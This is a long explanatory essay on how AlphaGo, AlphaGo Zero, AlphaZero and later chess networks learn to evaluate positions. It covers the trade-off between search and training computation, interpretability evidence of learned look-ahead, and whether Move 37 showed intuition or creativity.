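Forecasts based on past trends can miss a sudden increase in effort. Brundage found that earlier Go programs had run on at most about 36 ordinary processors, except for one from Facebook that also used 64 graphics processors. AlphaGo's largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. On the smallest hardware DeepMind tested, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. Its lead over earlier programs therefore came partly from better methods and partly from much greater resources. Nobody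 could have predicted from the ratings of programs built by one or two people that Google would assign 15 to 20 researchers to the problem.

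## How AlphaGo and AlphaZero learned to judge positions

AlphaGo judged positions using neural networks, programs whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the computer compares the network's output for each example with the right answer and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error.

### Learning from people, then from self-play

DeepMind began with a policy network, which estimates how likely each legal move is to be worth playing. Silver and colleagues took about 30 million positions from 160,000 games on the Go server KGS, all played by people ranked sixth *dan* or higher. For each position, training raised the probability of the move the person had chosen. Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors. On a million positions set aside for testing, the best version of the network picked the expert's move 57.0% of the time, compared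 with the previous record of 44.4%.

AlphaGo played its matches with a faster, slightly less accurate version of the network. The most accurate version reached 57.0% by averaging its answers over eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took 55 milliseconds per position. The match version was right 55.4% of the time and took about 5 milliseconds. When the team put the slower version into AlphaGo's search, the program won only 5% of its games against the one using the faster version, because the added accuracy did not make up for the lost search time.

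A network trained this way learns to imitate people, which is not quite the same as learning to win. The team therefore trained a copy to win by having it play 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. Training made the copy's moves more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. After a day of this training, the copy beat the original network in more than 80% of games, with neither searching ahead.

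### The value network that memorised its lessons

AlphaGo also had a value network, which estimated who would win from a given position. It served the same purpose as Deep Blue's evaluation function.

The obvious training method, showing the network every position from the human games together with the result, failed. Consecutive positions in a game differ by only one stone but have the same result, so 200 positions from one game are closer to one example than to 200. The network memorised the results of individual games, and its average squared error was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones.

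The cure was to take only one position from each game. That required far more games than people had recorded, so the team generated 30 million by self-play. In each game:

1. The computer picked a random point in the game, up to move 450.
2. The policy network trained on human games played both sides until just before that point.
3. The computer made one completely random legal move, to add variety.
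4. The stronger policy network, the one improved by self-play, finished the game for both sides.

The value network was trained only on the position after the random move and the game's final result. After a week of training, its error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. It judged unfamiliar positions almost as well as familiar ones, so it could not have been relying on memory.

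The value network estimates who would win if the stronger policy network played both sides, not who would win with perfect play, so its estimates are only as good as that network's play. A single evaluation came close to the accuracy of having the policy network finish the game many times and counting the wins, but used 15,000 times less computation.

### How the networks guide the search

AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, like the Go programs before it, but the networks changed two of the steps. When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged two scores, one from the value network and one from a playout, a quick game to the end in which a much simpler policy chose the moves. That policy matched the expert's move only 24.2% of the time, but it chose a move in two microseconds.

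The networks also changed how the program picks which move to explore next. In the older rule, the bonus for uncertainty depended only on how often the program had tried a move. AlphaGo's rule also takes account of the policy network's opinion. The program explores the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* · *P* · √(total visits) / (1 + *N*)

where *Q* is the average score of the simulations that went through the move, *P* is the probability from the policy network, *N* is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the program explores. AlphaGo used *c* = 5 and scores from −1 to 1. The example below uses *c* = 1 and scores from 0 to 1 to keep the numbers simple, and leaves out all but two of the legal moves.

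| | *P* | *Q* | *N* | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 85 | 0.60 × 10 / 86 = 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Move B | 0.05 | 0.58 | 15 | 0.05 × 10 / 16 = 0.03 | 0.61 |

The policy network gave A a much higher probability than B, so A received most of the first 100 simulations. But the simulations of B had better results on average, and B now has the higher total. If both averages stayed the same, the program would try B another 61 times before going back to A, and B would have more simulations than A before the program had run 200 in all. AlphaGo plays the move with the most simulations, so it would play B even though the policy network initially favored A.

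The policy network trained only on human games worked better in this role than the stronger one improved by self-play. Silver and colleagues thought this was because people consider various promising moves, while self-play had trained the other network to focus on the single best one.

The team measured how much each part of AlphaGo contributed by removing it. These ratings are for AlphaGo running on one machine with five seconds per move. Crazy Stone, the strongest rival program, was rated 1929 on the same scale.

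| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete | 2890 |
| Without the value network | 2416 |
| Without playouts | 2177 |
| Without the policy network | 2077 |
| Playouts only | 1457 |

Removing any part of AlphaGo made it much weaker. The value network was new and judged positions more accurately than the playouts, but removing it weakened the program less than removing the playouts did. The two methods probably made different mistakes. A playout is a poor guide to strategy, but it ends in a finished game that the program can score exactly.

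### Fewer positions, more work on each

Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. AlphaGo made up for this, they said, by choosing positions more intelligently and evaluating them more precisely, an approach "perhaps closer to how humans play". It also learned its evaluation function through training, whereas people had written Deep Blue's by hand.

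The count of positions understates how much computation AlphaGo used. Evaluating a position with its networks took several orders of magnitude more computation than evaluating it in the traditional way. The count also leaves out the positions that playouts passed through. One processor thread could play about 1,000 of these quick games a second from an empty board. If all the processors in the version that beat Fan had worked at that rate, they would have passed through well over 100 million positions a second, about as many as Deep Blue examined.

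That version ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. Brundage pointed out that AlphaGo owed part of its lead to hardware, and DeepMind's tests measured how much hardware helped. AlphaGo was rated 2181 with one graphics processor, 2890 with eight, and 3140 with 176 spread over many machines. More hardware alone took the program from amateur to professional level, but the gains shrank. The last step used 22 times as many graphics processors and added 250 points, about half of what the value network contributed on a single machine.

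Brundage also pointed out that AlphaGo had not learned everything on its own. Its playouts used some hand-made features, and researchers who knew a lot about Go had designed the training. The policy network's input included not only the stones and the order of recent moves but also facts that programmers had chosen to compute, such as how many stones a move would capture and whether a ladder, a long forced chase across the board, would succeed.

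The extra information in AlphaGo's input helped modestly. A network that received only the stones and recent moves predicted 54.7% of expert moves, compared with 55.4% for the match version. When both used AlphaGo's search, it won 34% of games against the match version, a deficit of about 115 rating points.

The contribution of the human games was harder to assess. Brundage wrote in March 2016 that it was too soon to say whether AlphaGo could be trained by self-play alone, and that nobody would know how much it depended on the KGS games until someone tried this.

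### AlphaGo Zero

The following year, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that the team also removed the hand-made features, leaving only the stones as input. One network replaced the previous two and gave both the move probabilities and the estimate of who would win. The program used no playouts, so every evaluation came from the network.

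*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the training method. The network starts with random weights and no knowledge of Go. The program plays itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move. Training then adjusts the network to bring its output closer to two targets, the result of the game and the share of simulations that each move received in the search.

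A search usually finds better moves than the network proposes without searching, so the search results can serve as the second target, replacing the human expert moves used in earlier training. The improved network then makes the next search stronger, which produces better moves for further training.

In symbols, the training reduces

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

plus a small penalty that keeps the weights from growing too large. Here *z* is the actual result, *v* the result the network expected, *π* the share of simulations a move received and *p* the probability the network had given it. The sum runs over all the moves. Suppose that moves A and B in the earlier example each end up with half the simulations. The network had given them 0.60 and 0.05, so the second part of the error is −(0.5 × log 0.60 + 0.5 × log 0.05), or about 1.75. It would have been 0.69, the lowest possible, if the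 network had given each move 0.5. Training therefore raises the probability of B, and in similar positions the program will consider it much sooner.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, its play took some account of territory and of which groups would live. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use and later came to prefer some previously unknown ones. It learned to handle ladders only much later, though they are one of the first things people learn.

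After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It used four of Google's tensor processing units, which are chips designed for neural networks, while its opponent used 48. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games then won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals.

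The team had improved the network's design at the same time, so the 100–0 score does not show that human games had been holding AlphaGo back. In a separate test, two changes to the design each raised the program's rating by about 600 points. A fairer comparison used two networks of the same design, one trained on human games and the other by self-play. The self-play network was worse at predicting professionals' moves, but it was the better player within 24 hours. The answer to Brundage's question was that human games had been useful to AlphaGo but were not necessary.

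Although AlphaGo Zero was described as learning "from scratch," its designers gave it the rules, a method of scoring, a network laid out to match the board's grid, and the knowledge that a position is equally good when rotated or reflected. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on the fairness of contests between people and machines, adds that the program could not have learned the rules or the idea of tree search for itself, as people can. The designers supplied the search method, and the program learned to judge positions.

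### AlphaZero against Stockfish

AlphaZero applied the same method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It no longer used rotations and reflections of the board, since a chess pawn moves only forward. It used nearly the same settings for all three games but trained a separate network for each. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training.

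Chess programs had learned to evaluate positions before AlphaZero. One called Meep started with random weights, trained by self-play, and won 13 of 15 games against international masters. But people had chosen the features that Meep weighted, and all the notable learning programs in chess had kept alpha-beta search. AlphaZero used neither human-chosen features nor alpha-beta search.

AlphaGo and AlphaZero use Monte Carlo tree search, which suits a learned evaluation because such an evaluation is occasionally very wrong. Suppose that three continuations are all truly worth 0.5 to the player choosing between them, and that the network scores them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Minimax takes the highest score, 0.6, and passes the network's largest overestimate up the tree. Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, which gives 0.5 here because the errors cancel out.

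AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, and Stockfish 70 million. AlphaZero still won their 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses.

Many chess experts were impressed but objected to the match conditions. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, set out the main complaints in Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess*. AlphaZero and Stockfish each had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its methods for spending extra time at critical moments. The Stockfish version was a year old and ran on more threads than anyone had properly tested, with too little memory for storing positions it had already searched. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. He called the contest a comparison of "apples to orangutans" because the programs and their hardware were so different.

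The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero had a Google supercomputer while Stockfish had something like his laptop. That was true of the training, but AlphaZero played the match on a single machine with four TPUs. His better objection, reported in *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, was that the match was "dishonest" because Stockfish needs an opening book to play its best, though he doubted that a book would have changed the winner.

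DeepMind answered most of this with a longer match. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported it in December 2018 in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. chess24 called the new conditions much more rigorous.

| | First match | Longer match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins | 28 | 155 |
| Draws | 72 | 839 |
| AlphaZero's losses | 0 | 6 |
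| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57% |
| Time allowed | One minute per move | Three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores, as in the computer championship |

Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%. AlphaZero's lead fell from about 100 rating points to about 50, close to the lead that Deep Blue's score against Kasparov implied. But Deep Blue's score came from only six games, while AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 of a thousand, which made it clearly stronger than Stockfish. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book, and it won a match in which it had only a tenth of Stockfish's time.

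The complaint about hardware is hard to settle. In the longer match AlphaZero had the same number of processor cores as Stockfish and four TPUs as well, but Stockfish could not have used TPUs. In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) compared the speed of one TPU to that of a high-end graphics card, but warned that the designs were not directly comparable. Stockfish examined nearly 900 times as many positions as AlphaZero in the first match. AlphaZero was therefore far more selective, but because the hardware differed, this ratio does not measure how much computing each program did.

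AlphaZero still searched far more than a person does. A diagram in the same article shows a grandmaster searching hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands and the best traditional programs tens of millions. The machines' figures are for about one second of search. In the first match, which allowed one minute per move, AlphaZero could examine 4.8 million positions in that time and Stockfish 4.2 billion. Simon and Munakata put the limit for a human player at about 1,000. Measured by ratio, the amount AlphaZero searched was somewhat closer to Stockfish's than to Kasparov's.

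### Did the brute force move into training?

Scientific American wrote in December 2018 that Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov "via sheer computing power", whereas newer systems learned. A sceptic can reply that the newer systems also used sheer computing power, but earlier, in training. Romstad made a similar point when he called AlphaZero's "4 hours of learning" highly misleading, given the hardware used.

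During training, AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs solely to generate games of self-play. They produced 44 million games of chess in nine hours. The four-TPU machine that played Stockfish would have needed about 15 months to generate as many.

The figures for the whole series of programs don't follow as simple a pattern as the sceptic suggests. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), a paper on how human and machine learning differ, gives the figure for the version that beat Lee.

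| Program | Self-play games in training | Specialised chips in play |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, against Fan Hui | 31 million | 176 graphics processors |
| AlphaGo, against Lee Sedol | 100 million or more | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero, three days | 4.9 million | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 29 million | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 4 TPUs |

The three-day version of AlphaGo Zero played on fewer chips than its predecessors and trained on far fewer games, but each of those games took much more computation. In the 30 million games that trained the first value network, a policy network chose each move without searching. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, so for games of the same length it needed about 260 times as many network evaluations in total. By this measure, the sceptic is right that a great deal of computation moved into training.

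Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much computation during play could be replaced by more computation in training. He used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. On a 9 by 9 board, ten times as much computation in training reduced the computation needed during play by a factor of about fifteen, with no loss of strength. A program that needed to search 450 positions per move would need to search only about 30 after ten times the training. This trade-off held until the program was searching a single position.

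Another of Jones's results favours the sceptic. Strength rose smoothly with computation, by about 500 rating points for every tenfold increase, and he saw no sudden jump that might have marked a key insight. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. In Jones's Hex experiments, a program with twice its opponent's computation won about two thirds of the time. He compared this to a simple game in which each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws also wins two thirds of the time. He suggested that each program may just have a pool of strategies in proportion to its computation, and that the better pick wins, but he admitted that the resemblance might be a coincidence.

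Computation in training can therefore substitute for computation in play, and more of it reliably gives a stronger program. But a search during play analyzes one position, and most of the result is useless once the game has moved on, whereas training has to improve the network's answers across all the positions that might arise. Jones was at first surprised that the substitution was so easy, and thought this was the key difference between the two.

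AlphaZero also could not have worked through chess in advance and remembered the answers. If its training games averaged 80 plies, with 800 simulations per move, it examined roughly 3 trillion positions, about as many as Deep Blue could have examined in six hours. Chess has at least 10⁴³ positions by Shannon's estimate, so nearly every middlegame position in the Stockfish match would have been new to AlphaZero. A network that had only memorised its training games would have judged unfamiliar positions badly, as AlphaGo's first value network did.

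The objection is therefore right that AlphaZero needed a vast amount of computing, but wrong to call its method brute force. AlphaZero used that computing to learn how to evaluate unfamiliar positions. In the second section's terms, it began as a knowledge-free program and ended with enough knowledge to beat an opponent that searched nearly 900 times as many positions. If this counts as brute force, so does any learning that takes a great deal of practice.

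AlphaGo needed far more practice than a person. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* estimates that Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games, while AlphaGo had learned from 100 million or more, and asks what it would take to build a professional-level program that learned from only 50,000. The comparison is a little unfair to AlphaGo, because Lee also had teachers and books that passed on what other people had learned from millions of games over thousands of years. But AlphaGo Zero, which had no such help, still played nearly 100 times as many games in its first three days as Lee had in his life.

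## Strong play without search, and search inside the network

A program that wins by mere search should play badly without it. Researchers have tested this by turning off search in AlphaGo and its successors, so that the program processes only the current position and picks its move directly from the policy network's probabilities.

### Go without look-ahead

After training by self-play, AlphaGo's policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi without using any search. Pachi was the strongest open-source Go program, ranked at amateur 2 *dan*, and it ran 100,000 simulations per move. According to Silver and colleagues, the best previous network had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

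AlphaGo's network learned from human games and from self-play without search, so it had not simply absorbed the results of earlier searches. The one exception was the ladder information in its input, which came from a short search.

Without search, the network trained only on human games had a rating of 1517. The self-play version's results against it suggest a rating near 1750. AlphaGo's search with playouts alone was rated 1457, so one evaluation by the human-trained network was about as effective as five seconds of simulated games. Crazy Stone was rated 1929, and the complete AlphaGo 2890. The network alone played like a strong amateur, and AlphaGo needed search to play like a professional.

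A year later the network alone was far stronger. Silver and colleagues found that after 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3055 without search. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was rated 3144 on the same scale, so the network alone would have been a serious opponent for it. With five seconds of search per move, though, AlphaGo Zero reached 5185. If the rating formula holds over such a large gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

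### Chess without search

Chess looks like a harder test, because one overlooked capture can lose the game. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to imitate the chess program Stockfish. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning with each legal move in every position, spending a twentieth of a second on each move. This produced 15.3 billion examples, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

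The largest network had 270 million weights. It estimated the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program played the move with the highest estimate. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so the program usually made about 30 evaluations and never examined the opponent's replies, while de Groot's chess master considered 44 positions.

In fast games against people on Lichess, the program reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, each requiring a sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so it could not have solved most of them from memory.

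Much of what the network learned came from Stockfish's search, as a sceptic can still point out. But the network had to use those results to evaluate positions that Stockfish had never searched for it, and it did so without searching.

The program did much worse against other programs on Lichess, where its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons: people often resign lost positions in which a program would play on, the ratings of people and programs may not be comparable, and programs may be better at punishing the network's occasional tactical mistakes.

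The program also needed help to finish games. The network received only the current position, so it could not detect when a move would repeat an earlier one and allow a draw. In overwhelmingly winning positions it gave many moves almost the same score, and the program sometimes kept switching between different ways of winning. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule for repetitions. When the network's top five moves all had estimated winning chances above 99%, and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the program played the one Stockfish ranked highest, so it played without search only until the game was practically won.

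In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) think "grandmaster" goes beyond the evidence and prefer "master". Online ratings are well above those from ordinary tournaments, and nobody has tested these networks in games at classical time limits. The objection to the label is fair, but if search were a program's only source of skill, a program without it should play far below master level.

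Ruoss and colleagues also measured how much search added to AlphaZero and to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. The ratings come from a tournament between programs in which their own network was rated 2299.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network, looking one ply ahead | With 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
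| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

A search of just 400 simulations, which is tiny for a computer, raised the rating of AlphaZero's policy network by nearly 700 points and Leela's by more than 550. But Leela's value network, looking only one ply ahead, came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with that search.

Later networks closed that gap. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) changed how a transformer represents the relations between squares, since two squares far apart on a diagonal can be more closely related than two neighbours. Their network reached 2347 using only its policy, with about a thirtieth of the computation per move that Ruoss and colleagues' program needed. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, May 2026) reported 2374 for the policy of a newer network and 2466 for its value estimates one ply ahead. The second figure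 is almost the same as AlphaZero's with 400 simulations, although the two come from separate tournaments.

Miłosz and colleagues then trained the newer network further through self-play without search. The best version gained about 17 rating points, with a margin of error of 8, though they warn that picking the best of many versions probably inflated the gain. They also trained a version on puzzles alone. It solved 96.8% of them, up from 93.9%, but its rating fell by 258 points, so puzzle scores are a poor substitute for results in games.

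A network can judge a position correctly where a huge search fails. In one game between Leela and Stockfish, Leela was losing but set up a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break through. Monroe and Chalmers' network gave a 76% chance of a draw and put 93% of its probability on the only move that held the position. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still judged the stronger side to be winning by the equivalent of seven pawns. Monroe and Chalmers chose this example to show their network at its best, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

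### Looking ahead inside the network

A program that plays without search may still look ahead, if its network has learned to do so internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looks for signs of this in Leela's policy network. The network processes a position in 15 layers, and at each layer it holds a set of numbers for each of the 64 squares.

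In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The numbers the network computes for h4 should matter a great deal if it worked out the checkmate, but should have no special importance if it recognised the knight move only from the look of the current position.

To find out, the researchers took 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. They made a small change to each puzzle, such as removing a piece, that altered the best move. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced its numbers for one square, at one layer, with those from the changed position.

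In the later middle layers, replacing the numbers for the square where the third ply would land, such as h4, was enough on average to lower the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, except the one they had changed and the one where the first move landed. On average, that effect was enough to lower the probability from 50% to about 37%.

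The researchers also blocked connections inside the network. Some parts of the network pass information between squares along the lines on which a particular piece moves. When the third ply was a rook move, they blocked the rook connections leading away from the square where the rook would land, so the network could not use what the rook would do there. In 60% of puzzles, this reduced the odds of the right first move by a factor of at least about 4.5. Blocking the connections for other pieces had little effect.

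Finally, they trained a simple program to read the third ply from the network's internal numbers. The program was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when it read a network with random weights.

These experiments are good evidence that the network uses future moves to choose the present one, because interfering with the future moves changed the choice. But they cover only difficult tactical puzzles, and the network may not look ahead in quieter positions. Jenner and colleagues also did not test whether it compares different lines of play, as a search does.

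Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network considers more than one line of play. In 609 puzzles with two promising lines, he disturbed the squares that mattered to one line, and the network often switched to the other. He also found faint traces of moves up to the seventh ply. The results varied greatly with the type of position.

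Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found that a newer Leela network processed several possible moves largely in parallel. In one position, White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 29% and a pawn capture 36%. They attributed the mistake partly to the weight the network put on defending against threats near White's king.

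Mistakes this simple are rare. Miłosz and colleagues found that the same network solves 99.94% of puzzles with a checkmate in one move. But the mistakes fit a pattern that Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, an earlier layer had the right answer and the last layers replaced it, usually with a quieter move. The correct move was a sacrifice in 87% of these cases.

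Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and found that the look-ahead still worked. When they altered the network's internal numbers to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 that it had previously failed, but lost 129 others. The network's caution is probably sensible in most games, but it can lead the network to reject a win it has already found.

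### What search still adds

A search can correct such mistakes by playing out the moves and evaluating the results. In 97% of the puzzles where the last layers discarded the right move, Leela's value estimate was higher after that move than after the one the network chose, so looking one ply ahead would have shown that the chosen move was worse. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's full program recovers these solutions when it has enough time to search.

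Deeper combinations are harder for a network without search. In Miłosz and colleagues' tests, the newer Leela network solved 92.6% of checkmates in three moves, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. Little of this drop comes from longer puzzles requiring more correct moves. If the network had been as accurate on each move as it was on checkmates in one, it would have solved 99.7% of the five-move puzzles.

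*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) measures how much search helps a chess network trained with limited computing power. The network was rated 1658 using its policy alone and 3251 with 100,000 searches per move, but the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. A much smaller network, trained to imitate the first, reached 2873 with 100,000 searches, about 240 points less than the larger one reached with 10,000. The larger network's better evaluation outweighed a tenfold difference in search, although each of its evaluations also took more computation.

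*ELF OpenGo* (2019), an open reconstruction of AlphaZero, found that search still improved play substantially in Go. Doubling the number of simulations added about 200 Elo points, even for the fully trained network.

The strongest chess programs have combined the two approaches. Stockfish once scored positions with a formula written by people, as Deep Blue did. It now uses a small neural network, trained at first on scores from an earlier version that still used human rules. Since a chess move changes only a few squares, the network can update its previous calculation instead of starting again, which keeps it fast enough for a very large search. Monroe and Chalmers write that most modern chess engines use this combination.

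In April 2026 Stockfish won Season 29 of the Top Chess Engine Championship, its nineteenth title and its twelfth in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. It beat a newer program, Reckless, by 59–41. Leela lost the final in each of the six previous seasons, scoring between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100, according to a list by Blass (2026) in the TalkChess forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal*.

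Leela has beaten Stockfish in shorter events, including the final of one of the championship's cups. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues credit these wins to their new network. It added more than 100 rating points to the full program when it replaced an older one of about the same size. By comparison, 14 months of work on Stockfish, from version 16 to version 17, added about 46 points.

### Calculation and judgement

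To say that a program merely calculates is to assume that calculation and judgement are separate. They overlap in AlphaZero and Leela, although the programs' design, in which one part searches and another evaluates, seems to separate them. Leela's network does some looking ahead of its own, and both programs train their networks on the results of searches, so what a program has to calculate now can become part of its network's judgement after more training.

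A network still differs from a search because it puts every position through the same number of layers, however difficult the position is, while a search can continue for as long as the clock allows. It is reasonable to call the network's work judgement and the search's work calculation, if we accept that judgement may include looking ahead. By this definition, AlphaGo Zero's network, using judgement alone, was roughly as strong as the program that beat Fan Hui, but all of today's leading chess programs also use calculation.

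The experiments on Leela also bear on McDermott's argument that grandmasters cannot know from introspection how a good move comes to them. Leela's network produces its move in a single pass, with no visible list of variations, and researchers had to alter its internal numbers to discover that future moves had influenced the choice. This shows that a move can appear all at once and still depend on looking ahead, though it does not show that a grandmaster's brain works the same way.

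## Whether learned judgement is intuition or understanding

People who had said that a winning Go program would need intuition could either accept that AlphaGo had acquired some or say that its learned judgement was something less. Which response is right depends on whether by intuition they meant fast recognition, a grasp of the game's concepts, or conscious insight, each of which needs different evidence.

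### Recognition, concepts and conscious insight

Herbert Simon defined intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman took up the phrase, according to Farnam Street's *Daniel Kahneman and Herbert Simon on Intuition*. *Expertise and Intuition*, which compares three psychological theories, gives the examples of a radiologist who diagnoses a disease almost instantly and a grandmaster who sees the good move. Experts often cannot explain how they reach such judgements.

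Simon's view rested largely on experiments he and William Chase published in 1973. They showed chess players a position for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master remembered far more pieces than weaker players when the position came from a real game, but had almost no advantage when the pieces were placed at random, so the master's general memory was no better. Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and that each chunk brings suitable moves to mind. Simon estimated that a grandmaster knows about 50,000 chunks.

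*Intuition in chess* reports a more direct test of quick judgement. Researchers briefly showed positions to 63 players, from candidate masters to world-class grandmasters, and asked them to evaluate each one. Differences in skill accounted for 44% of the variation in their errors. The task is much like that of a value network, which also has to estimate who is winning from the position alone.

Psychologists disagree about how much of a master's skill is recognition. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst argued that search matters more than Chase and Simon had claimed. Gobet disputed this conclusion in *A reply to Chabris and Hearst (2003)*. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in contrast to Chabris and Hearst, held that experts grasp a situation as a whole, without reasoning about it. In *Concepts without intuition lose the game*, Gobet (2012) considered Dreyfus's view too extreme and concluded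 that chess players depend on both intuition and deliberate search.

Understanding, as used here, requires more than recognition. A player who understands chess has concepts such as king safety and can apply them in positions unlike any seen before. Conscious insight, which is different from both, is the experience of seeing why a move works or of finding it beautiful. According to Le Roux, Lee Sedol told AFP the day before his match that robots would "never understand the beauty of the game" as people do.

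A program's games can show whether it recognises good moves, and researchers can look inside its network for concepts. Neither settles whether the program has conscious insight, and Searle would say that no amount of such evidence could.

By Simon's definition, AlphaGo's policy network has intuition, because it picks out good moves in a single pass over the position and cannot explain its choices. The lack of explanation means little, though, since the network has no way to explain anything. Simon's definition is also easy to meet, and people who credited AlphaGo with intuition usually meant something more impressive, with a single move as their favourite example.

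### Move 37

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played the 37th move on the fifth line from the edge, where players traditionally thought such a stone gave the opponent too much territory. Professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win, and he calls the move creative.

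After the game David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, looked up the program's calculations. AlphaGo had played the move even though its policy network, which made the first assessment of each position, had put the chance that a human would play it at one in ten thousand. About 325 points were still empty, so spreading the probability evenly across them would have given the move about thirty times as much.

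The search outweighed that impression. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that the move must have scored very well in the simulations to make up for such a low probability. This follows from the formula AlphaGo used to divide its simulations among moves, which gives each move a bonus that shrinks as the move is tried. If the program had run 100,000 simulations with the settings published for the version that beat Fan Hui, a move with a probability of one in ten thousand would get a bonus of 0.16 before its first try, on a scale where scores run from −1 to 1. After nine tries the bonus would be below 0.02, and after 99 it would be below 0.002. The bonus can get such a move a few tries, but further tries depend on good results. AlphaGo played the move with the most simulations, so move 37 must have received more than any alternative.

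"Intuitive" is therefore a poor description of the move. The value network used something like intuition to judge the positions that the move led to, but AlphaGo had to search to reach those positions. A human player does something similar when a move looks wrong at first but calculation shows that it leads to good positions.

The word "creative" fits better. According to Google DeepMind, Lee had assumed AlphaGo was merely a machine working from probabilities, but changed his mind when he saw the move. Lee (2024), in *8 years later*, argued less convincingly that AlphaGo "has to be creative, not just calculative" because Go has so many possible configurations. But Fuego also handled far more positions than it could examine, mostly by playing random games.

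A better reason to call the move creative is that it was original and good. The policy network had learned from human games, so the one-in-ten-thousand figure roughly measures the move's originality. Hassabis sets a higher standard for what he calls true invention: a program would have to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, rather than a new strategy for an existing game.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

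One good move is weak evidence about whether a program has concepts. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for them in the network itself. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so any human concepts in its network must have come from playing chess against itself.

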